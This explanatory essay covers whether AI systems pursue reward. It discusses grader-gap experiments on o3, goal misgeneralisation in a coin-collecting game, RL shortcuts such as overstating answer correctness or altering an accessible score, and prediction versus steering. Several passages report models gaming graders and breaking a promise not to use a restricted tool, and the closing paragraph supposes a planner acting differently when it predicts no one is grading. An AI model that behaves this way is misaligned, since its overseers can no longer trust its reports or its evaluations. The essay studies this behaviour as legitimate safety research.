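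Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each further on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leaders preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

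The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies used the compact form. If the copy that believed graders liked the compact form used it 70 per cent of the time and the other copy 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero.

The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, stayed comparatively small. Beliefs about the grader also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that later proved necessary to finish the task. Late in training, its beliefs about the grader affected whether it kept the promise much more than they had early on.

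To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which one each model had been trained to please. They also measured an average grader gap of 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flawed rewards.

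This is good evidence that training can make a model act on what it believes a grader wants. It doesn't refute Turner's prediction, which is about systems that pursue the reward signal itself. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else. Their o3 results also come from versions without safety training.

### Planning with a learned estimate

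*When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that Turner's claim doesn't apply to people, who plan at least some of their important decisions, or to any other capable agent. Turner himself had said he was writing about model-free methods. A planner has to score the futures it predicts, so it does pursue something.

What a system steers towards can still differ from its reward. AlphaZero's reward depends on the result of the game, but its search usually stops long before the end, so it relies on its value network's estimates for most of the positions it foresees. Suppose one move wins 60 per cent of the time but leads to a position that the network puts at 55 per cent, while another wins 50 per cent of the time but leads to one it puts at 65 per cent. If the search stops there, the program will choose the second move. It is steering towards a high estimate, which is only sometimes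 the same as steering towards a win.

A chess program can play millions of games and correct errors in its estimates. An agent in a changing world can't try everything, and some mistakes would end its learning. It may also avoid the experiences that would change its estimates. People who refuse an addictive drug often do so because they foresee that taking it would change what they want. A planner that had learned to value clean rooms might similarly avoid the reward button, and so keep a target that differs from its reward.

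*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes its learning. Once training stops, the agent still acts towards those states but no longer revises them, whereas people pursue and revise their goals at the same time. Reward can therefore determine which target a system learns without being that target.

### Running past the coin

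The best-known example of a skilled system with the wrong target is a 2022 experiment that Højmark and colleagues mention. An agent learned to play a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level.

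Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so training didn't favour either goal. The agent kept its skill in the new levels but didn't pursue the coin. The experiment doesn't show that the agent had any internal picture of the end of the level, because a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

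In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a picture in a language model navigating a grid. In one version of the task, the model needed a key to open a door, and it reliably fetched the key. In two others, the key was irrelevant, but the model still tended to move towards it. This resembles the behaviour of the agent that ran past the coin, although the language model may have learned that keys matter from its training text rather than from rewards.

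Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. A small neural network was right about 70 per cent of the time and a linear probe only 20 to 39 per cent, so the model had a rough map in a form that was hard for a linear probe to read. Its moves broadly agreed with that map. The model therefore went after something else even though it could find the goal on its map.

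Ordinary scores can fail to reveal this kind of error. In four controlled environments, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models learned shortcuts such as overstating how correct their answers were or altering a score they could access. In some cases, their normal performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. The agent in the coin game would also have looked perfect as long as the coin stayed where it was.

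### Why targets don't converge

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why better training improves a system's predictions more reliably than its targets. They divide intelligence into prediction and steering, and argue that prediction has an objective standard because there is only one world to check it against.

The standard has to be chosen carefully. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain. If the score is the probability it gave to what happened, an honest forecast scores 0.68 on average, but a forecast of 100 per cent scores 0.8, which rewards exaggeration. If the score is the logarithm of that probability (to base 2), the honest forecast does best, averaging −0.72, compared with −0.92 for a forecast of 95 per cent and −0.85 for 60 per cent. The logarithmic score also gives the same total whether the forecaster predicts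 rain and temperature together or one after the other.

Two forecasters with the same information should therefore come to agree as they improve. Steering has no shared standard of success, because people have different goals. Two opposing generals can be equally skilled, and a pineapple pizza is a success for someone who likes pineapple and a failure for someone who hates it. We therefore have to know what people are trying to achieve before we can judge how well they steer.

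Yudkowsky and Soares support this division with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that never wastes an opportunity acts as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a *utility function*, which gives the value of each outcome. Evidence can show the probabilities to be wrong, but the theorem allows any utility function. Aesop's fox confuses the two when it fails to reach some grapes and decides they are sour. It might then refuse to buy them cheaply from a rabbit who can jump higher, in which case it has either wasted its effort trying to reach them or missed a bargain.

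A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that if only behaviour counts, some utility function fits any behaviour. For example, the fox might value jumping at grapes rather than eating them. We can therefore learn little about real systems from the theorem unless we require the utility function to be reasonably simple.

Despite this division, a powerful forecaster may still need to do some steering. Good predictions often need experiments, and an experimenter who discovers halfway through that, say, the magnets are too weak has to change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. This applies less to a forecaster that learns only from fixed records, because it can't run experiments or change the past to make it easier to predict.

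### Joining a forecaster to someone else's target

Different people or machines can supply the goal, the knowledge of the situation, the planning and the action. Some writers on AI call this *decomposed agency*, and people already work this way.

| Arrangement | Goal | Knowledge | Planning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client and life coach | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| Patient who follows a prescription at home | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Patient |
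| Employer and web designer | Employer | Both | Both | Designer |
| Patient in a coma | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

A company can also pursue a ten-year goal that few of its employees care about, as long as each of them tries to satisfy a manager. The employees do have goals, but these may extend only to the next performance review. MONA relies on a similar split between a far-sighted overseer and a myopic agent.

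The same forecasts can serve different targets. Suppose a program predicts that a boat leaving at six in the morning has a 90 per cent chance of finding deep enough water and an 80 per cent chance of meeting a customs patrol. For a boat leaving at two, it predicts 70 and 10 per cent. The harbour master, who needs only deep water, picks six. A smuggler needs deep water and no patrol. If the two risks are independent, the chance of getting both is 18 per cent at six and 63 per cent at two, so the smuggler picks two. The program has no target in either case, but the program and the smuggler together have both a target and foresight.

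The smuggler can't get the whole plan for a long task in advance. Soares argues that a complete plan has to cover every surprise, and the possible sequences of surprises multiply quickly. The smuggler therefore has to report back and ask again, or let the system run by itself. One commenter replied that nothing stops people from asking for the best action at each step. This keeps the target outside the forecaster, but a short program can ask the questions and carry out the answers. The whole arrangement then keeps returning to its target after each obstacle, even though the model inside it would work just as well for a different one.

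A forecaster without goals may also make other systems more dangerous. People once expected the first goal-driven machines to be poor planners, which would have limited the harm they could do. If good forecasters already exist, a machine that plans badly can use their predictions.

Planning for a target doesn't require sharing it. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it. But a planner may also have a target of its own that distorts its advice, as a consultant with a conflict of interest might. To look for such a target, someone could give the planner pairs of opposite targets, such as winning and losing the same game, and check whether it plans consistently worse for one kind. A planner that aims to get high grades from its grader might pass this test and still favour its own target when it predicts that nobody is grading.
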